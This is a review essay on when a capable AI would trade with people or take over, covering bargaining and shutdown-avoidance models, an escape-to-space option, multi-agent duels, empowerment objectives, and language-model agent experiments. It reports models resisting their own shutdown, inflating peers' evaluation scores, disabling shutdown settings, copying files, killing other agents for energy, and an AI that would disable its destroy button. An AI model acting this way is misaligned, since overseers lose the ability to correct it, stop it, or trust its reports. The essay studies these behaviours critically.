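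This total leaves out discounting, which can make a successful attack worth more than any number of exchanges. Salib and Goldstein suggest that with discounting, trade would just need more exchanges to come out ahead. But with a discount factor of 0.999 per exchange, an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999) = 3,000. Trade beats a successful attack only if the discount factor is above 0.9994. If the parties trade once a day, they must value a reward a year away at more than about 80% of the same reward today, which doesn't take unusual patience. If they trade once a year, they must value it at more than 99.94%.

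Even with contracts, mutual attack remains a Nash equilibrium, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Trade adds a second equilibrium that is better for both, but each side must be confident enough that the other will choose it. If the whole series of exchanges is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a probability of one in six is enough.

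Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but both involve groups of people who remained useful to each other and needed much the same things to live.

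### Does trade solve the problem of growing power?

Salib and Goldstein recognise that humans might attack an AI before it grows stronger. They think trade avoids this danger because it benefits both sides, unlike a right that merely transfers something from humans to the AI.

The four-period example partly supports them. Suppose that peace allows trade, which adds t to each period's prize. The human could receive the whole first prize, now worth 100 + t. The later AI still demands 275, so it would leave the human up to 25 + 3t from the other three prizes. Waiting is then worth up to 125 + 4t to the human, compared with 150 from war, so a fairly small gain from trade (t above 6.25) is enough to keep the peace.

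But the gain from trade must last. If the AI becomes so capable after the first period that it no longer needs anything from the human, t disappears from the later periods, and waiting is worth at most 125 + t. Trade in the first period would then have to add more than 25. Better technology could make an AI both stronger and less dependent on people, so the gains from trade may run out when the human needs them most.

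Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AIs for related reasons. An AI with a right to improve or copy itself freely could change the balance of power very quickly. An AI with a broad right to privacy could also hide its strength, making it harder for each side to judge who would win a conflict.

### What humans would have to offer

An AI might initially trade with people because they own things it wants. Once it has bought those things, it would need another reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could be that reason, even if AI systems become better than people at every task.

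Arguments for trading rely on comparative advantage: you can gain by hiring someone less skilled than you if that frees your time for more valuable work. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in earnings. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant is slower.

AI systems can copy themselves, so they may never be short of time in this way, but they could be short of computer chips. An AI that wants to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that its chips can keep working on primes. People don't need those chips to live, and the AI could pay them with something that takes little computing, such as the formula for a vaccine.

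If the AI is short of energy, the argument for trade fails. People need energy to survive, and by assumption the AI can do every job with less of it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Their proposal therefore works only if human work uses little of whatever the AI needs most.

Even if that condition holds, comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than working alone, not that it is better than taking. The lawyer is better off paying the accountant than doing her own taxes, but she would be better off still if she could force the accountant to do them for free. For an AI that could take over, the comparison must also include the land and materials that people use, and any work it could force them to do.

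### When taking might fail

Arguments that an AI would take over often assume that it could do so easily. If it might fail, it must compare the gamble with its best peaceful option. Let B be the value of that option, W the value of a successful takeover, L the value of a failed one, and D the value the AI places on avoiding what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. Takeover is the better choice only if its probability of success s satisfies

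s > (B + D − L)/(W − L)

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed one 0, and the AI has no scruples, so D is 0. If its peaceful option is worth 60, it needs a 60% chance of success to justify a takeover. If the peaceful option is worth 90, it needs 90%, and scruples worth 5 raise the required chance to 95%. An agent that has already made all the paperclips it wants, and would use more resources only to recount them, would gain very little from a takeover. A 1% chance of losing the paperclips could therefore deter it.

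People could make takeover less attractive to an AI by giving it more of what it wants in peacetime, as well as by making takeover harder. Takeover is also less attractive if the AI needs allies, because it has to share the gains with them.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would fight to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step while it is running. Under human control, it faces a probability p of permanent shutdown at each step. It can instead spend a step taking over, at a cost C, after which it earns 1 a step forever. Takeover always succeeds. It is worthwhile if C is below

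γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the reward the AI expects after taking over, and the second is the reward it expects if it never takes over. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the terms are 99 and 50.25, so the AI would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to escape human control. An AI with γ = 0.9 that faces a 10% risk would give up at most 3.74.

The result changes considerably if takeover can fail. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown, then in the first case even a takeover that requires no sacrifice is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 50.25/99, or about 51%, of the time. The result also depends on the reward after takeover. If losing human cooperation halved the AI's reward, it would expect 49.5 from a takeover that was certain to succeed and required no sacrifice, so it would do slightly better under human control. But if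 seizing the world's resources doubled its reward, it would expect 198 and would be willing to give up nearly 148 to take over.

Saklakov then adds a human who can either trust the AI or shut it down first. He concludes that peace can't be stable unless the AI would lose by taking over, because the human would otherwise expect an attack and shut it down first. However, he keeps the AI's incentive to take over fixed whatever the human does. In his model, the AI gains from taking over only because it might be shut down. If trusting the AI meant never shutting it down, the shutdown risk p would be 0, and the AI would lose a step's reward as well as C by taking over. Even cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% per step reduces the largest worthwhile cost of a takeover from 48.75 to about 8.

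So peace is possible in this model even with an AI that doesn't care about people, if people can credibly promise not to switch it off. That promise would be dangerous if the AI might also gain resources by taking over, a possibility the model excludes.

### A third option

An AI could also escape human control by moving away. Potapov (2026) argues in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* that a capable AI could build its own industry in space, for example on Mars, over several decades or a century. It would depend on Earth for precision parts at first, so starting a war would cut off the supplies it needed to leave. As it became more independent, its risk of being shut down would fall without a fight.

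Potapov doesn't calculate how much difference this would make, but Saklakov's formula gives a rough estimate. If an AI has γ = 0.99 and its 1% risk of shutdown per step ends once it is independent, the largest loss it would accept for an immediate takeover falls from 48.75 to about 42 when independence takes 100 steps, and to about 15 when it takes 20. The chance to leave therefore greatly reduces the incentive to fight if the AI can leave soon, but reduces it only slightly if the wait is long. The effect would be larger if, as Potapov expects, early conflict also did lasting damage to the AI's prospects.

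People might prefer to stop the AI while they still could, as in the four-period example, because once it had its own industry beyond their reach, it would have less reason to keep promises it made while it depended on them. Potapov acknowledges that neither side may be able to make credible promises, but hopes that a long period of dependence would give people time to improve their oversight. His argument works only if the AI depends on Earth for long enough that it would lose a lot from early conflict, and if people accept that this dependence will end.

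### An agent that doesn't need to trade

Some earlier writers claimed that trade and cooperation are convergent instrumental goals, so intelligent machines would behave ethically out of self-interest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that the claim holds only while cooperation is the easiest way to get resources from people. They think this is a reasonable assumption for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. But a machine that no one could stop from rearranging the Earth would not have this reason to cooperate.

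The bargaining model leads to the same conclusion. If the AI is certain to win and would lose nothing by fighting, it will accept only the full prize of 100. If it would lose 1 by fighting, it will leave the human at most 1. Tarsney likewise expects the single-agent argument to be most predictive when an agent has a real chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

Salib and Goldstein largely agree about this case and leave it out of their model, which covers AI systems strong enough to threaten people but not to be sure of winning. They think even a superintelligent system might still gain from trade, because human work could save it something it is short of. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion depends on the AI being able to take what people have with little loss to itself, and on its goals giving it no reason to spare them.

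People might be able to ensure that an AI would always lose something by taking. Salib and Goldstein mention a device that would automatically destroy resources the AI wants if it took over, similar to the Soviet "Dead Hand" system for launching nuclear weapons after the leadership had been killed. Suppose the device would destroy 30 of the prize of 100. An AI that was otherwise certain to win without losses would then get only 70 by force, so it could leave people up to 30 and be no worse off. The device has to be automatic because defeated humans would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. It would not protect people from an AI that could disable it first.

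## What changes when there are three or more parties?

When one human bargains with one AI, extra strength gets either of them a larger share of the prize. With a third party present, strength also affects whom the others attack first.

### A duel with three shooters

In a puzzle that the Wolfram Demonstrations Project traces to a 1946 book, three people fight a duel until only one is alive. A hits the target one time in three, B two times in three, and C every time. They take turns in that order, and each can choose whom to shoot at. According to the website Futility Closet (2010), A should start by firing into the air.

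If A hits B, C shoots next and kills A. If A hits C, B shoots next and wins the remaining duel six times out of seven. If A misses on purpose, B and C fight each other. B shoots at C, because C would otherwise shoot B, who is a better shot than A.

B hits C with probability 2/3, and A then gets the first shot at B. A's chance of winning that duel, a, satisfies

a = 1/3 + (2/3)(1/3)a

because A either hits at once or gets another turn if both miss. So a = 3/7. If B misses C, C kills B, and A has one shot at C, which succeeds one time in three. The survival chances are therefore

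- A: (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 25/63, or about 40%
- B: (2/3)(4/7) = 24/63, or about 38%
- C: (1/3)(2/3) = 14/63, or about 22%

Aiming at C would lower A's chance to 31%, and aiming at B would lower it to 26%.

The player who never misses is the most likely to die. But C also shoots last, so comparing C with the others doesn't show that accuracy is to blame. A fairer test changes C's accuracy and nothing else, and lets everyone choose their best targets again:

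| C's hit rate | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.5% |
| 1/2 | 44.3% | 45.7% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |

When C's hit rate is 1/4, C is the worst shot of the three, so A and B shoot at each other and C fires into the air until A or B is dead. If C's hit rate rises to 1/2, C becomes a better shot than A, so B shoots at C instead, and C's chance of survival falls from 40.5% to 10%. Further improvement helps C because B is already shooting at C, but even perfect aim raises C's chance of survival to only 22.2%.

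C would do best to be strong and look weak. If A and B wrongly believed that C hit only a quarter of the time, they would shoot at each other, and C, if it never missed, would survive 93% of the time. C would also do well to shoot first, because it would kill B, face a single shot from A, and survive two times out of three. Extra strength is dangerous to C only if the others notice it and can act before C does.

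### Does strength provoke a coalition?

Scholars of international relations disagree about the same trade-off. Kenneth Waltz held that a state with too much power provokes others to combine against it, so a state that wants to be safe should seek only as much power as it needs. John Mearsheimer held that great powers are driven to seek as much power as they can get because no state can be sure what the others intend or how much power would be enough.

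Suppose three states each have a strength of 1, and a state's chance of winning a war is its share of the total strength on both sides. Against one rival, each state has a 50% chance. If one grows to 1.5, it has a 60% chance against either rival alone, but only 43% against both together. Growing to 1.5 therefore makes it safer only if the others have less than about a 58% chance of combining. If it grew to 3, it would have a 60% chance even against both.

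So Waltz's advice is better for a state that must grow slowly while others watch, but Mearsheimer's is better for a state that can outgrow any coalition before it forms. Salib and Goldstein would withhold rights to free copying and broad privacy from AI systems. Those rights would make it easier for an AI system to outgrow a coalition in this way.

Even rivals who see the danger may not act together, because each would rather have another do the fighting. Mearsheimer calls this buck-passing. A does it in the duel by shooting into the air, so C never faces A and B together. Shooting at C instead would lower C's chance of survival from 22% to 15%, but it would also lower A's from 40% to 31%.

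### Helping one person among several

Power can also shift between people without any attack. An assistant that works for one person may make things harder for another just by ignoring them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures how often this happens in Disempower-Grid, the gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an AI assistant.

The researchers measure empowerment by how much an agent's choice of action reveals about where it will be three steps later. In a one-step example, an agent picks one of four directions at random. If all four are open, its choice determines which of four cells it reaches, so its empowerment is 2 bits. If boxes block two directions, two of the choices leave it where it is, and its empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If it can't move at all, its empowerment is 0.

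The researchers generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four types of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach its current goal. They counted a bystander as disempowered if its empowerment over the whole episode was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

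| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered when assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered when assistant pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant can do less harm to the bystander. Among assistants that maximise the user's empowerment, those that could move any box did less harm than those that could move only adjacent boxes. The researchers suggest that the less restricted assistants have more ways to help the user, so fewer of those ways happen to get in the bystander's path.

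The assistant's objective matters most when the assistant can freeze the bystander. An assistant pursuing the user's goal often froze a bystander that moved near the user, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the assistant's plans. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, since it calculated that empowerment by assuming the bystander would move at random.

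In other layouts, the harm was less direct. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never freed it because freeing it wouldn't have benefited the user.

The percentages depend on what the assistant is compared with. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free the trapped bystander by accident. Compared with that, leaving the bystander in the corner counts as disempowerment, even though it would have been just as trapped with no assistant. The researchers also designed the layouts so that the user starts in a cramped spot with boxes beside it. The rates show that such harm is easy to produce on small, crowded maps, but they aren't estimates of how often real assistants harm bystanders.

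As a partial remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 110 other layouts where agents had to collect a key before entering their goals. The assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. People who pay for an assistant may not want one that reduces their own reward to help bystanders, even if the bystanders would prefer it.

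### Counting everyone's power

A simple sum also ignores how power is distributed. Four bits of power for the user and none for the bystander add up to the same total as two bits each, so an assistant maximising the sum has no reason to prefer the equal split. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an aggregate of human power that favours people who have little.

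Heitzig and Potham estimate the probability that a person could reach each of many possible goals, given how people actually behave and what the AI will do. A goal that takes longer to reach counts for less. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal the person has. Each goal adds the square of its probability to the person's effective number of options, n. Two goals that the person is certain to reach count as 2, while four goals with a 50% chance each count as 1, because Heitzig and Potham want the AI to prefer reliable options. The person's power is log₂ n, so two certain options give one bit of power and four give two bits.

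Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, adding an unreachable goal shouldn't change a person's power, and if someone's life splits into two unrelated parts, their total power should be the sum of their power in each. They leave open how strongly to prefer reliable options, but they think squaring is a natural choice.

To combine several people's power, their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in effect has the AI keep this sum small:

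1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + …

If the user has 16 options and the bystander has 1, the sum is 1/16 + 1 = 1.06. If each has four, it is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The AI prefers the equal split because the sum is lower. When people have many options, taking one option from someone can be worthwhile if another person with equally many gains two, or if another person with twice as many gains five.

Heitzig and Potham chose this formula partly to protect a person's last choice. Reducing someone from two options to one adds 1/2 to the sum. Another person who already has two options contributes only 1/2, so no number of extra options for that person can make up for the loss.

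This protection holds with two people but fails with three, because gains to two people can together outweigh the third person's loss. Suppose three people have two options each, so the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the AI leaves one of them with a single option and gives the others five each, the sum falls to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. The AI would therefore leave that person with no choice.

A larger value of ξ, an exponent that changes each 1/n to 1/n^ξ, would make the protection stronger. Taking away a person's last choice would then add 1 − 1/2^ξ, and gains for each other person with at least two options could offset at most 1/2^ξ. To protect one person's last choice against gains for a million others, ξ would need to be about 20. At that value, the AI would give almost no weight to improving the lives of anyone who already had a few more options than the worst-off.

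The earlier paper also works out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would often share resources equally, and it would ask people to confirm instructions they might have given by mistake. It would also protect itself, since people lose power if they lose a helpful AI, so survival is an instrumental goal even for an AI whose only aim is to empower people. If it had a pause button and a destroy button, it would usually disable the destroy button and leave the pause button working, but it might disable both if it thought itself very useful.

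With several people, the AI might also mislead them about one another to keep them cooperating. This could happen when everyone would do better by cooperating, but each person will cooperate only if they expect the others to. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the gap between what people expect others to do and what those others will do.

The experiments testing this approach used only a gridworld with one robot and one human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the human's way, without knowing where the human wanted to go. This supports the idea that an AI can help without guessing people's goals, but the experiments didn't include anyone else whom the robot could have helped or harmed.

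### When everyone has their own agent

People may each have their own AI instead of sharing one. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies this case. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act, but the results affect the principals.

In the opening example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to a car and the beachfront road 2, but congestion lowers that value by 3 for each car if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the beachfront road. Suppose the passengers value the routes exactly as their cars do.

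| | Second car takes motorway | Second car takes beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| First car takes motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car takes beachfront | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If one car had taken the beachfront, the passengers would have averaged 4. They end up with the lower average even though both cars understood their passengers and made no mistakes.

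Sourbut and colleagues separate four things that can go wrong:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do. It is 1 if the agent gets the best result available to it and 0 if it gets the worst.
- Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences match one another. It is 1 only if they all want the same outcomes.
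- Collective capability is how far the agents get beyond the worst equilibrium towards the highest total they could achieve, for instance through communication or binding agreements.

In the example, individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Collective capability is 0 if both cars take the motorway, and would be 1 if they agreed to take turns.

Perfect individual alignment guarantees only that each agent ranks outcomes as its principal does. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals can still lose almost everything they could have gained, even if each agent is also perfectly capable individually. For example, a prisoner's dilemma might give each side 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 101 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent gets 1 more for its principal by cheating, whatever the other does, so both principals end up with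 1 instead of 100.

Similar goals don't always prevent this. Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, whoever named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other gets 2 less. Both do well if they name high numbers, but each gains by going just below the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2. Sourbut and colleagues show more generally that the loss can approach the maximum even as collective alignment approaches 1.

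If individual alignment and both kinds of capability are perfect, the outcome is Pareto-optimal for the principals, meaning no other outcome would be better for one without being worse for another. But it may not give them the highest total value. Suppose two agents must choose between a plan worth 10 to the first principal and one worth 6 to the second. The first agent scores its principal's plan as 1, and the second scores its principal's plan as 3. Each agent has the right preferences, because changing the scale doesn't change which plan it prefers. But if the agents maximise the sum of their own scores, they pick the plan worth 6. To get the highest total for the principals, the agents must also weigh the principals' gains against each other correctly.

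Sourbut and colleagues prove that there are games in which perfectly rational agents get the best possible result, but slightly less rational agents can get nearly the worst. In their experiments with random games of about ten outcomes, though, capability mattered less than alignment, probably because coordination is easy in small games. The principals did better on average as any of the four measures rose.

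They also tried to estimate the measures from limited observations of how the agents behave and what everyone gets. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because judging whether agents could have done better requires knowing about outcomes they may never have produced. Principals may therefore find it easier to check whether their own agent shares their goals than whether a group of agents will work well together. The model takes each principal's choice of agent as given, so it leaves out strategic delegation.

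### Limiting how much others can affect you

An agent that can't rely on the others may try to depend on them less. In an assembly line, any worker can stop production, so a team may prefer a slower method in which each person works alone. Li and Dennis turn this idea into a training objective for AI agents. They define one agent's power over another as how much the other would lose, compared with what it expects, if the first took the worst possible action for it for one step. Each agent then maximises

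task reward − λ × (others' power over it)

where λ says how much reward it would give up to be safer.

In one of Li and Dennis's games, a risky action earns 3 if the other player behaves as expected and 0 if the other player attacks, while a safe action always earns 2. If an agent gives weight λ to the possibility of attack, it values the risky action at 3 − 3λ and the safe one at 2, so it chooses safety when λ is above 1/3. It would make the same choice if it believed the other player would attack with probability λ. Li and Dennis use this connection to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in which all agents make the best trade-off between reward and safety.

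In a later experiment, two agents were trained to cook soup in a video game. Both could reach a pot in the middle of the kitchen, and each also had a private pot further away. They made the most soup, nine portions, when one agent used the shared pot and the other used its private pot. But the agent using its private pot could then ruin the soup in the shared pot by adding a wrong ingredient. When both used their private pots, they made eight portions.

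Li and Dennis compared training for reward alone with two ways of limiting power, using λ = 0.25. One occasionally replaces a cook's action with a hostile one during training, and the other subtracts a penalty for power at every step.

| Training method | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Occasional hostile actions | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
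| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

With the penalty, the cooks gave up about a tenth of their reward and had about 60% less power over each other.

In a more dangerous version, the wrong ingredient caused an explosion that reduced the reward by 100,000. Li and Dennis set λ to 0.0001. The penalty again lowered the reward to about 94, and it reduced each cook's power over the other from more than 100,000 on average to less than 140. Training with occasional hostile actions didn't work reliably, because the cooks rarely encountered one. When the hostile cook always tried to interfere, the agents learned to avoid explosions but lost more than a third of their reward.

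The equilibrium result also covers agents with conflicting goals, but Li and Dennis tested only cooperative settings, and only one small game had more than two agents. Their measure is harder to use with rivals because it compares the worst action another agent could take with the one it is expected to take. An enemy already expected to do its worst therefore counts as having no power. In the three-way duel, C always shoots B when it gets the chance, so by this measure C has no power over B.

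Agents with different goals could also satisfy the objective in less friendly ways. A cook can become safer by moving to a private pot or by locking the other cook out of the kitchen, as states in Mearsheimer's theory make themselves safer at their neighbours' expense. Even moving to a private pot could be risky among rivals, because two agents that no longer need each other lose less by ending the relationship.

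## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

The soup-making cooks learned from a reward the researchers had defined. Researchers have also experimented with agents based on large language models, which learn mostly by predicting human text. A prompt describes the agent's situation and the actions it can take. The model replies with an action, a program works out the consequences, and the next prompt describes them.

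Suppose a language-model agent kills another to get its energy. The other agent's presence may have given it an instrumental reason to attack. The model may instead be imitating what people do in stories about famine, or the prompt's wording may have suggested the attack. The best way to find out whether other agents make a difference is to test the same model with the same goal, first alone and then with others, but few studies do this.

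### The same model alone and with a peer

Tests of single models provide a baseline. InstrumentalEval has 76 tasks in six categories based on the classic instrumental goals. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and the result is the share of responses that score at least 0.5. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) applies the test to successive training stages of one model, OLMo-3. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions, to separate a bias towards self-preservation from the effects of a particular scenario.

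Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* compares how four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3) made decisions about shutdown with and without another model in the context. When GPT-4o considered its own shutdown, it tried to preserve itself 1% of the time without another model in the context and 43% of the time with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2% to 83%. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻¹³), and a p-value that small implies roughly 100 or more runs per condition. The models didn't all behave alike, and Yang describes three patterns: overriding the decision, refusing on ethical grounds and complying fully.

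The single-agent argument can't explain the increase, because under that argument a model has the same reason to avoid shutdown in both conditions. The peer may have created a new instrumental reason, but mentioning a second AI also changes the text the model is continuing, perhaps making it more like a story about machines that resist their makers. Replacing the peer with a human colleague or an irrelevant second machine would help to separate these explanations.

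### Protecting someone else

Some models also protect their peers, as Potter and colleagues reported in 2026. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes an independent replication. In these experiments, a model either evaluated another agent's work or managed the server that held that agent. If the model did its job properly, the other agent faced shutdown or deletion. Some models instead inflated the other agent's score, disabled the shutdown setting or copied its files to safety.

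The replication tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. The text reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship with the peer, but an appendix lists 100. In most scenarios, models protected a peer more if they had worked well with it before. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from those in the original study by more than 20 percentage points, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

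A model could have an instrumental reason to protect a good colleague who may help it again, much as repeated trade gives each side a reason to keep the other alive. But the models also skewed their evaluations in favour of peers that had been uncooperative. When the researchers replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the four models they tested protected the human about as much. This counts against a special loyalty between AI systems. The models may have been imitating how people treat colleagues, or they may value useful partners of any kind. Telling a model that it would never work with the peer again would help distinguish these explanations.

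Gemini 3 Flash protected peers more often when it reasoned more, but Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did so less often. If models protected peers because they had worked out that it was useful, one might expect more reasoning to make the behaviour more common. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it recognised the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

A model on its own has no peer to protect, so peer protection can't be tested in a single-agent setting. The experiments therefore can't show whether the presence of other agents changed the model's goals or only gave it something new to protect.

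### Killing for energy

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), resources are scarcer. The agents live on a 30×30 grid based on an older simulation called Sugarscape. They use up energy at every step, collect more from cells that contain it, and die when they run out. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

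In Masumori and Ikegami's harshest test, two copies of a model started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to collect. Standing still uses one unit a step, so killing the other agent gives the survivor up to 20 more steps. They then repeated the test with the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" added to the prompt. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch a treasure from the far side of a strip of deadly poison.

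| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Complied despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their averages and standard deviations in the two-agent test fit six trials for each model and prompt. So GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the normal prompt and in one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence made no difference, a gap that large would arise about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami also write that Gemini 2.5 Flash's attacks disappeared under the normal prompt, which contradicts their table.

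GPT-4o's drop in attacks, if it is real, fits a model that writes a different kind of character when the prompt mentions a game. Masumori and Ikegami instead read it as a sign that the attacks reflect a genuine survival instinct, which isn't triggered when the model thinks it is playing a game. But the extra sentence doesn't change how much energy an agent gains by killing, so an agent that wanted to survive in the simulation would have the same reason to attack under both prompts. The normal prompt also encourages the model to write a character, because it asks each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings" before it acts. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive." The exact word for the attack seems to matter less. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack".

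The researchers did run agents alone, but to study how the agents search for food, so those runs can't be compared with the attacks. The poison test is closer to a single-agent test of self-preservation, because the danger doesn't come from a rival. Of the four models that usually avoided the poison, only GPT-4o ever attacked, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time but always went into the poison. This suggests that the two results don't come from one general wish to survive, which should have made the models that avoided the poison attack as well.

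Avoiding the poison isn't clearly disobedient either. The prompt included a warning that agents would soon die if they stepped in it, and a dead agent can't bring back treasure. The models that always complied advanced only about 7 cells, roughly half as far as they did when the path was safe. The agents that avoided the poison may therefore have reasoned like the robot that protects itself in order to fetch coffee, rather than putting survival ahead of the task.

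Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behavior to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) supports the idea that text alone can have this effect. In that study, researchers trained a model on responses that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, which involved no rival, the model played a university help-desk assistant while the university moved its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident, but the model recommended keeping itself available through the move.

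### Sharing a reserve

A rival can cause problems without attacking anyone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same model play households that draw electricity from a shared reserve. They tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, running each ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs of 24 rounds. The households couldn't communicate. Each household's prompt included an instruction to keep up its own supply and a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce what everyone had later.

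Together the households needed 11 kWh from the reserve in each round. The reserve refilled fastest when it was half full. When it could replace at least 11 kWh a round, all three models kept it near or above half full. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, the models drew too much, and the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The households then had to get electricity from the public grid, more than 93% of it in the second half of the run.

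Self-interest alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 would each hold back enough for the reserve to last, because they would need it later, while less patient households, with a discount factor of 0.90, would drain it. The language models behaved like the less patient households, although the prompt had told them to keep up their supply for as long as the run lasted. A patient agent with that goal had an instrumental reason to preserve the reserve, but the models didn't act on it.

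The researchers say that poor planning, a weak grasp of how the reserve refills, or a failure to coordinate could each produce this result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what an ideal planner in charge of all four households would do, but didn't run a language model in that role. Doing so would have helped to narrow down the cause, because if a single model had still drained the reserve, rivalry between models couldn't have been the reason. When they increased reasoning effort at the 9.17 kWh level, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%, but GPT and Grok didn't improve.

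### Voting on who must leave

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a way to coordinate. Five copies of a model shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needed seven fish a round. They could propose laws, written as short programs, and pass them by majority vote. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or remove a member. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs per model in each condition.

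When there were enough fish for everyone, 52.5% of runs lasted all 12 rounds without starvation if the agents couldn't pass laws, and 75% did if they could. The difference wasn't statistically significant once Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, where the lake could eventually supply only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents, the share was 0% without the ability to pass laws and 2.5% with it. The agents often proposed laws that would remove someone, but they passed only 1.6% of these laws when a preview showed who would be removed.

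The agents' situation clearly influenced their behavior. When Rehm gave the group a shared treasury of 100 units at the start of the harshest version, proposals to remove members almost disappeared. The success rate rose to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. This fits an instrumental explanation, since agents that can feed everyone have less to gain by removing someone.

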